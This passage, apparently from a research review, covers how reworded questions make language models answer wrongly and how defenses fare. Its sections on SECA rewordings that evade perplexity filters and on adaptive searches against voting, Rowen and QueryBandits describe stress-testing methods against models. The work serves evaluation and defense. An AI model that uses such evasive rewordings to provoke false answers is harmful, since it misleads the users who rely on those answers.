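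A language model first checks the question for 17 features, such as a negation, a rare word or an unclear reference. The program then estimates how those features affect the reward for each style. The most successful version, Thompson sampling, uses these estimates to draw a plausible reward for each style and picks the style with the highest one, so it keeps trying styles whose estimates are still uncertain. The reward combines a language model's judgment of the answer (60%) with two measures of how closely the answer's wording matches the answer key (40%).

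The researchers tested the program on questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in their original wording but got wrong in one to three of five altered versions. They gave the program one of the altered versions, and its rewrite earned a higher reward than that version 87.5% of the time. Always paraphrasing did so 44.9% of the time, and always adding detail did so 27.2% of the time.

The 87.5% win rate overstates the benefit, because an answer can win by matching the answer key's phrasing only slightly better. The average reward rose by only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm that ignored the 17 features won almost as often, at 86.5%. Such algorithms tend to settle on one style per question set, so choosing a style for each question may add little.

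When the program was given questions in their original benchmark wording, it learned to leave nearly all of them unchanged. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had memorized the benchmarks. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o already answered the questions correctly as worded, so rewriting them could only make the answers worse. In practice, each rewrite also needs to be checked to make sure it still asks the same question, since adding detail can change what the user asked.

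### Why filters miss fluent rewordings

Some defenses against adversarial prompts reject unnatural text, which tends to have high perplexity. This works against gibberish and clumsy word swaps. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B with financial filings, the average perplexity was above 200 for both word-swapping methods, but a filter with a cut-off of 200 would probably let most of SECA's rewordings through.

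Lowering the cut-off would reject more ordinary questions, especially from people who write unusual or imperfect English. It still wouldn't separate harmful rewordings from harmless ones, because a natural sentence can lead a model to the wrong answer. Fu and Barez cite work by Cao and colleagues, who found that perplexity could hardly identify the wordings that led to the worst responses, even with full access to the model.

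Besides relying on a weak correlation, filtering by internal distance requires the original question for comparison, and a deployed system receives only the version the user typed.

### Looking facts up

Retrieving documents can give a model facts it would otherwise fail to recall, but the wording of the question also affects which documents the system finds. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures the two effects separately. Llama-3.1-8B answered five rewordings of each question, using five Wikipedia passages each time.

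On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the passages retrieved for two rewordings overlapped by 32.5% on average (shared passages divided by all distinct passages in the two sets), so typically two or three of the five were the same. A language model judged that 77.8% of the answers agreed when each rewording retrieved its own passages, and 88.5% when all the rewordings used the same ones. Fixing the passages therefore removed about half the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that answers could still flip when a document was supplied.

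Average accuracy changed little between the original questions and the rewordings. The experiment had no version without retrieval, so it doesn't show whether looking facts up prevents more flips than it causes.

Training the model that reads the passages made a larger difference. The training used a variant of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind *Hallucination-R1*'s rewriter. The model writes four answers to each of six rewordings of a question. Each answer gets one reward for resembling the answers to other rewordings and another for matching the answer key. On TriviaQA, agreement rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and exact matches with the key rose from 56% to 77%.

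In tests on the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, rewarding both agreement and correctness gave 60.0% exact matches, compared with 51.5% for rewarding only agreement and 54.0% for rewarding only correctness.

Ordinary fine-tuning on reworded questions and their correct answers lowered Llama's exact matches on TriviaQA from 56% to 24%, but raised them from 8% to 22% on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. Reworded training data can therefore hurt performance, depending on the task and the training method.

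### Running a new search against the protected system

None of these remedies for question answering was tested against a search for rewordings that adapted to the remedy. Such a test would treat the model and its defense as one system and use the system's final answers to guide the search.

To test a fine-tuned model, the tester would run SECA again or train a new rewriter against that model, because a lower flip rate on the old rewordings might only mean that those particular rewordings no longer work. The tester should also run an equally long new search against the unprotected model.

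Against a voting system, a rewording would succeed only if it changed the result of the vote. The search would therefore have to find questions whose own rewordings lead to the same wrong answer. Even if the search succeeded, it would need more answers from the target model. With five votes per candidate, testing SECA's 270 candidates would take 1,350 answers for each original question.

Rowen keeps its first answer whenever the later ones agree, so an adaptive search would try to find wordings that make all of them agree on the same error. Against QueryBandits, it would look for questions that the model still answers incorrectly after the program has rewritten them. Both tests would need to check that the attacker's version means the same as the original question. For QueryBandits, the tester should also check the program's own rewrite, to tell whether the attacker's wording or the defense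 changed the meaning.
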